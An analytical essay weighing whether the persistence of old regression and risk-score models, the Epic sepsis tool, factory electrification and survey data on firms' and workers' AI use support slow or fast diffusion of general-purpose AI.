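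*Model Risk Management* (2026), the matching bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. Until this year, examiners' official guidance on scoring models included a document older than gradient boosting.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law from the 1970s, requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The agencies' new guidance on model risk doesn't change this legal duty.

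Regression makes it easy to comply. The lender multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and a typical one. If the weight on late payments is 0.4 and the applicant has three where a typical borrower has none, late payments add 1.2 to the sum inside the regression formula. If the applicant's debts add only 0.3, late payments come first in the letter. Lenders with boosted trees need a further method to divide up the prediction among the facts about the applicant. One such method is SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a fact over different combinations of the other facts. Baesens and colleagues describe it as popular in the industry. The law makes complex models more work to use for lending, but it does not prohibit them.

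Baesens and colleagues attribute demands for explainable and unbiased models in Europe to data-protection law, banking rules and the EU's AI Act. However, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Medical-device review applies to the product, regardless of who buys it. Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, where a significant later change to the model can require a new submission, so manufacturers have a reason to leave an authorised model unchanged. Since the end of 2022, US law has weakened that reason by allowing the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance. The rapid growth in authorisations of AI devices suggests that review delays new methods more than it blocks them.

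### Switching costs

An organisation that replaces a model often has to change much of what depends on it. A lender's other software may use the credit score to set interest rates and credit limits and to pick out applications for staff to check, with a separate cut-off for each. If the new model scores a borrower at 640 where the old one gave 680, the lender has to reset all those cut-offs, even if the new model ranks borrowers better.

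The data can be a bigger obstacle. Replacing a ten-input regression with a 200-input model requires 200 reliable fields instead of ten, all available at the moment of decision and recorded in the same way as in the training data. Some may be in another department's database, and others may have changed meaning when the organisation last replaced its software.

Staff also know things about an old model that nobody has written down. An experienced loan officer may know that the score is too harsh on people who have just moved to the country and routinely correct for it. With a new model, that officer has to discover different faults. Contracts also delay replacement when a vendor supplies the model, the data feed and the support together, or when a business partner has agreed to accept a particular score.

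Keeping a narrow model can be a rational choice. A manager who expects a 1% gain from a new model may rightly decide that it isn't worth a year of work on the surrounding systems. But the same work can hold back a large improvement, particularly if the department that would pay for the change isn't the one that would benefit.

### The Epic sepsis model

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use Epic's sepsis tool as their example of why caution slows the spread of complex models. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that is easy to miss early on. Many US hospitals keep their medical records in Epic's software. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the tool from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It released the first version in 2018.

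In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes during each stay. The researchers identified sepsis from a combination of federal surveillance criteria, diagnostic codes and clinical signs, and found it in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

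The tool's AUC was 0.63. Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the study's alert threshold, a score of 6, the tool caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, so there were about seven false alarms for every correct alert. Clinicians had often already spotted the cases it caught. Only 183 of those cases involved patients who had not received antibiotics promptly.

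Epic objected that the threshold was too low, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic has a stronger argument about the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own definition, which relied on billing codes, but thought that definition too imprecise to be useful to clinicians. Some evidence also suggests that the tool helped patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the tool's warnings.

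The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an order is a good sign that a patient has sepsis or soon will. This makes the model look accurate when it is tested on old records. In real use, the hospital's system receives the order only after the doctor has acted, when a warning is of little use, so Narayanan and Kapoor are not quite right to say that the information would be unavailable. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that found the tool could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

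The essay attributes the failure to errors that are hard to catch in "complex models with unconstrained feature sets". The tool did draw on many kinds of data, but its model was a penalised logistic regression, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. This is ordinary logistic regression with a correction that keeps the weights small. In form, it belongs with the simple risk scores that Narayanan and Kapoor contrast with complex machine learning. The case supports their caution about large sets of inputs and about trusting a developer's own tests, and anyone considering a more complex model has reason to share it. The case doesn't show that regression is safe, or that a more complex method caused the failure.

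The Epic sepsis model also counts against the idea that safety concerns reliably slow adoption in medicine. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it by the time the 2021 validation appeared, three years after the tool's release. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* says it is in more than half of US hospitals, though that figure may be for Epic's records software, which is about that widely used. Because the tool came as part of that software, hospitals that already used Epic had little to install. Switching costs protect an old model from outside competitors, but they can also help a new model spread when the existing supplier provides it.

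Hospitals could also stop using the sepsis model quickly. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, within four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses complained of too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later found that daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% in the early weeks of the pandemic, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

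Epic replaced the regression with boosted trees in 2022. It also adopted an international clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital adjust the model to its own patients. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems and reported in 2026 that the new version was better on every measure at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Because several things changed at once, the improvement can't be attributed to the trees alone. False alarms remained a serious problem. To catch 60% of cases, the four systems needed alert thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on the same 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

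By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Which causes point to slow institutions

Suppose regulators approved a better model overnight and a contractor installed it for free, with every cut-off, data feed and contract already adjusted. An organisation that had kept its old model because of validation rules or switching costs would switch at once, but one whose old model was already adequate would gain almost nothing. The card issuer would keep its trees because they would still be faster and cheaper to run.

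Therefore, only validation and law, and switching costs, are signs of slow institutions. The other two causes would keep narrow models in use even if every institution adopted useful technology immediately. They could also disappear without any reform if new models became much more accurate or much cheaper.

The organisations that kept Epic's first sepsis model were probably slow to switch. The new version was clearly better in all four health systems that tested it, so the old one being good enough is a poor explanation for keeping it. Running cost is also an unlikely reason for a model of that size. The remaining explanations are the work of local testing and adjustment, or inattention. Wong and colleagues give no reason, and the count alone doesn't show which it was.

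## How strongly does their persistence support slow diffusion?

A card issuer with a fast, cheap and accurate fraud model would keep it whether AI was spreading quickly or slowly elsewhere, so its choice is weak evidence about how fast AI spreads. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. The strength of that support is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. If the ratio is 1, the observation supports neither hypothesis over the other.

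Suppose "slow diffusion" means that general-purpose AI will take decades to change how most organisations work, and "fast diffusion" means that it will take less than ten years. The observation is that many organisations still use narrow models for consequential decisions. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

odds on slow diffusion afterwards = odds beforehand × P(observation | slow) / P(observation | fast)

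Someone undecided about whether diffusion is slow starts with odds of 1 to 1. This person might put the probability that old models persist at 0.95 if diffusion is slow, and at 0.80 even if it is fast, because many of them are good enough. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so the models' persistence moves the odds to 1.19 to 1 and raises this person's probability of slow diffusion from 50% to 54%.

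If newer models are clearly better at the same tasks, organisations that adopt AI quickly would have replaced most of their old systems. The probability of still finding old systems in use might then be 0.30 if diffusion is fast and 0.90 if it is slow. Finding them would be three times as likely under slow diffusion, which would raise a 50% belief in slow diffusion to 75%.

These probabilities are illustrations, not estimates. The two results differ mainly because they assume different probabilities that old systems would persist under fast diffusion, which depends on how much organisations would gain by switching. American courts look closer to the 54% case, because a model with two features nearly matched COMPAS. Epic's first sepsis model looks closer to the 75% case, because its successor beat it at every site that tested both.

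The weak evidence from Narayanan and Kapoor's roughly 50 applications adds up to less than it would if the applications were independent. Ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.19 would raise an undecided person's confidence to 85%, but ten with a single shared cause are worth little more than one. For example, if complex methods add little to predictions from tables of personal data, that one fact could keep regression in use in bail, lending and insurance.

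### Installed stock and new purchases

A list of the models that organisations run describes the installed stock, meaning all systems in use at a given time. This stock changes slowly even when every buyer prefers the new method. If organisations replace a tenth of their remaining old systems with new ones each year, about 73% of the old systems (0.9³) are still in use after three years. An observer could easily attribute that figure to institutional inertia, even though every system bought in those three years used the new method.

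More generally, organisations might replace a share r of their systems each year, picked at random, and use the new method in a share s of the replacements. After t years, the new method's share of the stock is

s × (1 − (1 − r)^t)

The table compares two markets after three years. Both replace a tenth of their systems each year, but 90% of replacements use the new method in the fast market and 20% do in the slow one.

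| | Old method's share of all systems | Old method's share of new systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fast market | 76% | 10% |
| Slow market | 95% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio, slow to fast | 1.25 | 8 |

The bottom row applies when a researcher picks one system at random and finds that it uses the old method. Someone undecided should then give the slow market a probability of 56% if the system came from the whole stock, and 89% if it came from this year's purchases. Asking organisations what they have just installed is therefore much more useful than asking what they run. The FDA's device list comes close to a dated record of new systems because it gives the date of each authorisation, but it omits the method.

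The share of new systems is also an incomplete measure, because a slow institution may buy nothing at all. Its delay then appears only as a low replacement rate, so a researcher needs both numbers.

Stock turnover explains why transformers are absent from Narayanan and Kapoor's list much better than it explains why other complex methods are rare. Wang and colleagues finished searching in February 2023, less than six years after the first transformer paper. If a tenth of systems were replaced each year, more than half would have predated transformers, even if every later system used them. But boosted trees had been around for about 23 years, so at the same rate only 9% of systems would have predated them. If regression still dominates these applications, as Narayanan and Kapoor report, many organisations must have chosen it again when they rebuilt their tools, or gone decades without rebuilding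 them. This is the best evidence the old models provide for slow diffusion, although FICO's tests suggest that some of those organisations chose well.

Epic's sepsis model provides rare data on a changeover between versions. After about three years, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one. If most of the 95 had switched from the old version, roughly a fifth of its remaining users were switching each year. That is twice the turnover in the example, though these hospitals did not have to change supplier.

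### Selection and counting

Narayanan and Kapoor's list consists mostly of high-stakes decisions about individuals. Such decisions are subject to validation, appeals and lawsuits, so a researcher who looked only at them would find caution even if every office and warehouse had reorganised around AI. The list is a reasonable sample for testing whether AI spreads slowly in courts. But for the economy as a whole, the systems on it would be nearly as likely to persist under fast diffusion as under slow, so the likelihood ratio falls back towards 1.

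The list also selects for difficult prediction, because the outcomes depend largely on events after the decision. Simple models therefore start with little disadvantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not select the applications for their old methods. Doing so would have made the evidence worthless. For less consequential work, they rely on other evidence in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, such as how little time people spent using generative AI. The selection problem arises mainly when readers treat the old risk scores as a sample of the whole economy.

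The choice of unit can change the answer just as much. A hypothetical bank has 40 regression scorecards, each of which decides 1,000 business loans a year, and one transformer that checks 10 million card payments. If the loans average £250,000 and the payments £40, the old method's share looks like this:

| Unit | Old method's share |
|---|---|
| Systems | 98% |
| Decisions | 0.4% |
| Money | 96% |

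A study of unfair refusals should probably count decisions, and a study of economic effects should count money or hours of work. A list of applications provides none of these figures. Evidence about old models should meet the same standard that Narayanan and Kapoor apply to high adoption figures for generative AI: it should show how intensively people use the technology, whether it assists or replaces workers, and how serious the consequences are.

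### New technology beside the old

A new technology can also spread widely without displacing the old one, because people use it for additional tasks. The historian David Edgerton collected many examples of old and new technology in use together. In *The Shock of the Old* (2008), he points out that steam power was more important in 1900 than in 1800, both absolutely and relatively. Since the late 1960s, the world's factories have made many more bicycles than cars each year. In 2004, a B-52 bomber from the 1950s carried NASA's experimental X-43A, built to fly at several times the speed of sound, into the air for a test.

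One of his photographs shows a farmer in Washington State in 1941 with a combine harvester and twenty mules to pull it. Tractors had been displacing horses and mules in some areas for 25 years. The mules are evidence that tractors replaced animals slowly, but the farm was still highly mechanised, and a survey that counted only draught animals would have missed the combine.

Edgerton is suspicious of the idea that society lags behind its inventions. He traces it to the nineteenth century and says that academics were calling it "cultural lag" by the early twentieth. He argues that nearly every technology has alternatives, so someone who still uses an old one may have chosen it because it suits the job.

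People had to find new uses for electric motors before the motors could replace steam engines. Where steam engines were already established, motors could hardly compete on energy costs, according to ETHW's *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines*. They could compete only by doing something that steam couldn't easily do. Language models seem to have entered British finance in a similar way, through legal and human resources departments. A bank could come to depend on them for correspondence, contracts and programming while keeping all its scorecards. For that reason alone, we should be fairly likely to find old models even if AI spreads quickly.

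### Factory electrification

The history of electricity is better evidence for slow diffusion than the regression models are, because it concerns ordinary factories rather than a list of unusually sensitive decisions. Edison's Pearl Street Station, the first commercial central power station in the United States, opened in 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Factories began using electric motors about two years later. Yet in 1899, motors still made up less than 5% of the power capacity driving factory machinery, and only 3% of American homes had electric light (David 1990). Devine (1983) estimates that steam engines provided around 80% of factory capacity at the turn of the century.

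Electricity's share then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow start largely to existing plants, which were designed around water or steam power, still worked, and weren't profitable to replace. Many owners added motors to these plants, with each motor turning a shaft that powered several machines (group drive). When investment picked up in the 1920s, firms built new plants with a separate motor for each machine (unit drive). Without heavy overhead shafts, they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and place the machines in the order of the work.

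The productivity gains came with the new plants. For about three decades, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that users may own a technology for a long time before they get much out of it.

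The same figures show why the installed stock is a poor guide to the future speed of change. Economists often describe diffusion with an S-shaped logistic curve. A curve that passes through 5% in 1899 and 50% in 1919 predicts 81% for 1929, close to the actual figure. On that curve, electricity was already spreading at a steady underlying rate in 1899, when steam still seemed secure. An observer who knew only that 95% of capacity had no electric motors could not have told whether the change would take another 20 years or 100. The logistic curve works only for shares of users or capacity, however. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies stop following it once researchers also measure how intensively people use them.

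Electrification also had causes with no obvious counterpart in AI. Utilities cut their real prices substantially after 1914 to 1917, partly because political changes had freed them from most municipal regulation. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped raise the price of industrial labour, relative to other prices, to 50 to 70% above its level a decade earlier, and employers raised their hiring standards. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to the combination of electrification and these labour-market changes. The next technology therefore need not have the same 40-year delay. David (1989) had already cautioned that an analogy between computers and dynamos would have many limitations if readers took it very literally.

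### How long technologies take to arrive

One case could be unusual, so it helps to look at many. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to 31 technologies and estimates a mean lag of 41 years across 139 countries.

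| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Both studies found that newer technologies arrive sooner after they are invented. Fink and colleagues found that this lag fell by about 0.9% for each later year of invention among technologies invented before 1990, and by 5.7% among those invented after 1990.

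The evidence for an acceleration since 1990 is weak, though. It comes entirely from three generations of mobile network, 2G, 3G and 4G, and the data record how many people live within a network's coverage, not how many use it. Recent inventions also haven't existed long enough to show long lags. Norway introduced 4G in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so they could not show a 20-year lag for any country. The estimate for advanced economies uses only 12 observations, so Fink and colleagues urge caution about it.

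How fast a technology seems to spread also depends on the starting date. Solar power looks slow partly because the count starts with the first silicon cell at Bell Labs, long before panels were cheap. For today's AI, the count could start with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the first transformer paper in 2017, or the neural-network research of the mid-twentieth century. Its spread would look much faster counted from 2022 than from the mid-twentieth century.

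A bigger difficulty for the comparison is that these lags measure only when a technology arrives in a country. Economists also estimate how intensively the country then uses it, and *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) treats the two separately. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, so its lag measured by first use was close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that without changing their forecast, which concerns depth of use.

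Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Because they measure intensity relative to the advanced economies, we can't tell from their figures whether the leading countries now take less time to put a new technology to full use. Adoption lags have shortened, but the time from adoption to full use, which was the longest part of diffusion in the electric factory, remains unmeasured.

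### Software that helps with its own installation

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, a capable AI system can write the code that connects a new model to an old database, reset the cut-offs in the surrounding software and draft the documents for validation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat how much this ability would speed diffusion as a central disagreement. People who expect rapid diffusion think that highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. Those who expect slow diffusion think that regulation, liability, organisational change and physical infrastructure will cause delays however capable the systems are.

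Some of the delays in electrification clearly don't apply to AI. AI companies can use the existing internet, and WIPO finds that technologies that use existing infrastructure spread quickly, while those that need new networks face significant delays. Replacing software also rarely requires demolishing a building. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that AI might even adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies required people to restructure jobs around them. If so, AI would require a shorter search for new ways of working than the one that delayed the electrification of factories.

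Other delays don't depend on how fast anyone writes code. Suppose a lender needs 12 months to connect and document a new credit model and another 12 to see whether borrowers repay. If AI cuts the first task to one month, the whole project takes 13 months instead of 24, which is less than twice as fast. An online shop with the same 12 months of technical work may need only a week of live testing. Its project would take about five weeks instead of a little over a year, which is almost ten times as fast. The lender could save time by testing the model on past loans, but good results on past records can mislead, as they did with Epic's sepsis model.

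Competition could speed diffusion further. Second Thoughts points out that start-ups, or countries with little regulation, might adopt AI early and out-compete cautious rivals. A new lender has no old system to replace, so it can start with the new method and take customers from older banks. This pressure is much weaker on courts and child-protection agencies, because the people they deal with, such as defendants at bail hearings, can't switch to a competitor.

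We can't tell from history how much self-installation matters, because no earlier general-purpose technology could install itself. Both sides accept that electrification took decades, so the likelihood ratio on this point is close to 1, and old regression models provide even less evidence. Sarma and colleagues doubt that gradual evidence will resolve the matter and think it may be necessary to see how systems far more capable than today's deal with these barriers. This is also a problem for people who expect fast diffusion. To support a forecast that AI will remove the obstacles to its own use, they need examples in which it has done so, such as replacement projects that took two years before organisations had AI agents and now take two months.

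### What the argument can still claim

The persistence of old models supports slow diffusion most strongly in courts, child protection, insurance and consumer lending. Institutions in those fields have to justify decisions about individuals, and the outcomes that would test a new model often take months or years to appear. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how common regression still is, organisations have kept using it for more than two decades when they could have replaced it. Foundation models will probably take many years to take over these decisions, even if staff use them every day for other work.

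That forecast depends on policy. Genetically modified cotton took roughly ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the US but only five in South Africa, a difference WIPO attributes partly to streamlined approval. If a better model existed, a government could shorten the delay considerably by easing the rules on risk scores.

Medicine is a less convincing example of decades-long delay, because hospitals quickly adopted Epic's first sepsis model and many have since moved to the second.

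The persistence of old models is almost no evidence that AI will spread slowly through advertising, translation, programming or office work, where mistakes usually do less harm and results come sooner. Some of these fields have already replaced their models, and in others general-purpose AI does work that no narrow model did before. Electrification is still a reason to expect even these fields to reorganise slowly, but it is an analogy with a technology that needed new wires and buildings. Direct measures of how many people use AI at work, for how many hours and on which tasks are better evidence of how fast it is spreading.

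## How fast is general-purpose AI spreading?

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, but it assists with only about 6% of the hours Americans work. People who think AI is spreading fast usually cite figures like the first, which measure reach (how many people or firms use it at all), while those who think it is spreading slowly prefer figures like the second, which measure intensity (how much of their work people use it for). Neither figure measures AI's effect on output, profits or jobs.

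### How many firms and people use AI

The best record for US firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. AI use has risen since then, and a consultant's compilation of the survey, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, gives 17.3% for mid-November 2025, 21.8% for late July 2026 and 24.6% for the start of October.

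The Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in "any of its business functions". In October 2026 it began asking about "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, with a note that this was formerly called AI. The new name seems to have had little effect on the answers, since 24.2% and then 25.0% of firms said yes in the next two surveys.

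The earlier change to the question made a large difference. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart, based on the old question, that appeared to show AI use falling at large companies. Only about 12% of companies with at least 250 employees were answering yes at the time. On the broader question, about 30% answered yes by February 2026 and 41% by October. Many of these companies had probably been using AI in their offices all along.

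Firms also tell the Bureau whether they expect to be using AI in six months. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, described by TechInformed, compared these forecasts with what happened. Firms were too optimistic in 2023 but nearly right by late 2025, when just over 20% expected to use AI and just over 21% did so two quarters later. The newest forecast is 28.2%, according to UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис*. If it is accurate, that share of firms will be using AI by the middle of 2027.

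Surveys of workers give much higher figures than surveys of firms. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. They survey about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 online each quarter and weight the sample to match official statistics. They treat their figures as a lower bound because people may not notice AI that is built into other software.

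Much of the gap comes from the size of firms, because a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank with 50,000 staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

The highest figures come from unusual groups. Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, counts a customer as an adopter if it paid for any AI product that month. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) calls the result a share of "all businesses", but Inc. Russia points out that Ramp's customers use digital financial tools more than most firms do. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its own training programme for small businesses, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).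 Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, over a third of whom worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) summarises the widest official count, which covers firms with at least ten employees in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD.

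| Group | Share using AI | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD firms with 10 or more staff | 20% | 2025 | IT-Online |
| US businesses with employees | 25.0% | To 1 November 2026 | Kent Applied |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers, generative AI for their job | 45% | May 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
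| Ramp's US customers, paying for AI | 56.8% | October 2026 | Inc. Russia |
| Goldman Sachs programme graduates | 86% | August 2026 | The Tribune |
| McKinsey's respondents, regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% | May to June 2026 | Benaich |

The Census series is the safest guide to speed because it asks a representative sample the same question each time. In that series, use rose by about two fifths in under eleven months. Comparing a figure from the top of this table with a later one from the bottom would wrongly suggest explosive growth.

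Individuals have taken up chatbots faster still. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months. They think the chart captures people who will look at anything with enough buzz, and note that a year later the total was apparently only 200 million. Their criticism of the chart is fair, but curiosity is a poor explanation for the hundreds of millions who came afterwards.

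Generative AI use varies widely by age. Across the OECD in 2025, 68% of people aged 16 to 24 used it, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74. Of the older group, 43% saw no need for it. They may change their minds, as many did about the internet, but internet use in that age group took ten years to rise from 58% to 87%.

### How much of their work they use it for

In their April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the early adoption figures by estimating how many work hours involved AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The essay gives the resulting gain in labour productivity as 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This is a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that AI makes an assisted hour 25% more productive. Narayanan included the same estimate in his World Bank slides under the heading "Adoption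 happens at human speed".

Later rounds of the same survey produced higher figures: AI assisted with 4.1% of US work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The increase from the essay's range to 4.1% means little, because Bick and colleagues changed how they asked about time after August 2024. The rise from 4.1% to 6.3% is a fairer comparison.

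Most of that rise comes from new users. The share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose by 39%, from 28.2% to 39.2%, while the hours rose by 54%. FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more. But Bick and colleagues, who run the survey, say weekly hours per work user have been flat since November 2024. According to the latest figures, AI helps a typical weekly user with about a sixth of their working time.

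The forecast for when AI will assist with half of all work hours depends heavily on the curve fitted to these data. A straight line through 4.1% and 6.3%, measured a year and a half apart, reaches 50% about 30 years from now. A logistic curve through the same two points reaches it in about nine. Under the definitions used earlier for diffusion, the first forecast is slow and the second is just barely fast. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that intensity of use doesn't follow logistic curves, which is a reason to distrust the nine-year forecast but doesn't make the 30-year one more credible.

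Forecasts of reach depend much less on the choice of curve. If the growth in the Census figures from November 2025 to October 2026 continues, half of US firms will be using AI by around the end of 2028 on a logistic curve, or by late 2029 on a straight line. So the disagreement about speed is mainly about depth, which we have measured for the shortest time.

Within firms and jobs, AI use is still limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Bick and colleagues asked workers which of the ten main tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they regularly used generative AI for. In over 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it for something. But even for the task where use was most common, reading documents to gather technical information, only 61% of the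 workers who did it regularly used AI.

They also found that people who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks, and that workers whose jobs include one task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that a worker only has to learn the tool once and then applies it more widely. If they're right, intensity of use should grow faster as this year's beginners gain experience. Hours per user are still flat, although a steady stream of light new users could be hiding an increase by pulling down the average.

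Spending is even more uneven than use. Inc. Russia reports that Ramp's median customer spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, less than the price of one $20 subscription. The top tenth spent about $801, and the median among the top 1% was $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimates that roughly 1% of Ramp's customers provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the whole group. Software engineering accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose.

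Some of the same data count against slow diffusion. Customer support's share of that spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Part of the increase occurred because engineering departments cut their payments after a summer peak, but few business functions can have changed their purchasing so much in four months. Spending also understates growth in use, because the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in one month.

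### What has changed as a result

The FRED Blog reports that workers surveyed by Bick and colleagues said AI saved them 1.6% of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The later figure averages about 53 minutes per 40-hour week across all workers, including those who never use AI. If employers turned all the saved time into output, the rise from 1.6% to 2.2% would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Employers surely don't, and workers probably can't judge accurately how long a task would have taken them without AI.

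In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported that AI had any effect on profits before interest and tax was flat at 37%. According to Benaich, the figure for large firms is based on roughly 620 people, each describing their own organisation. Many of them won't know what AI did to its profits. The share could also stay flat while profits from AI grew at firms that already had them. McKinsey ran the survey in May and June, so a company that started scaling agents in the spring had hardly had time to earn anything from them.

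Firms spend more on AI for programming than for any other use, and the same gap appears there. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release as they would have without AI.

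In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor offer the explanation that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the rest. In software, someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. But releases and downloads are crude measures of value. A firm might use the extra code to fix faults or build internal tools it never releases, and downloads depend on how many programs people have time for.

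Effects on employment are also small so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI, and that 66% of users relied on it only to support tasks that people still did. According to UA.News, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies publicly attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that employers never advertised.

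Narayanan and Kapoor predicted all this. It is weaker evidence for decades of delay than it looks, because the first few years would probably look similar whether diffusion took eight years or thirty. Factories, too, owned electric motors long before their productivity rose. Flat profit and employment figures would be stronger evidence after another few years of heavy use. For now, the flat hours per user are better evidence of slow diffusion, because in a fast transition existing users should already be handing more of their work to AI.

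### Doctors, lawyers and officials

Scott Alexander, a doctor who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor relied on the wrong examples. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he quotes their passage on regression models and calls the examples a relic of the 2010s, when criminal risk scores and sepsis predictors were among the few places where AI seemed useful. A hospital that bought a sepsis predictor needed meetings, a large budget, technical staff to connect it and training for its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT needs only a phone. Alexander argues that the most aggressive users therefore set the speed of adoption, however cautious their institutions may be.

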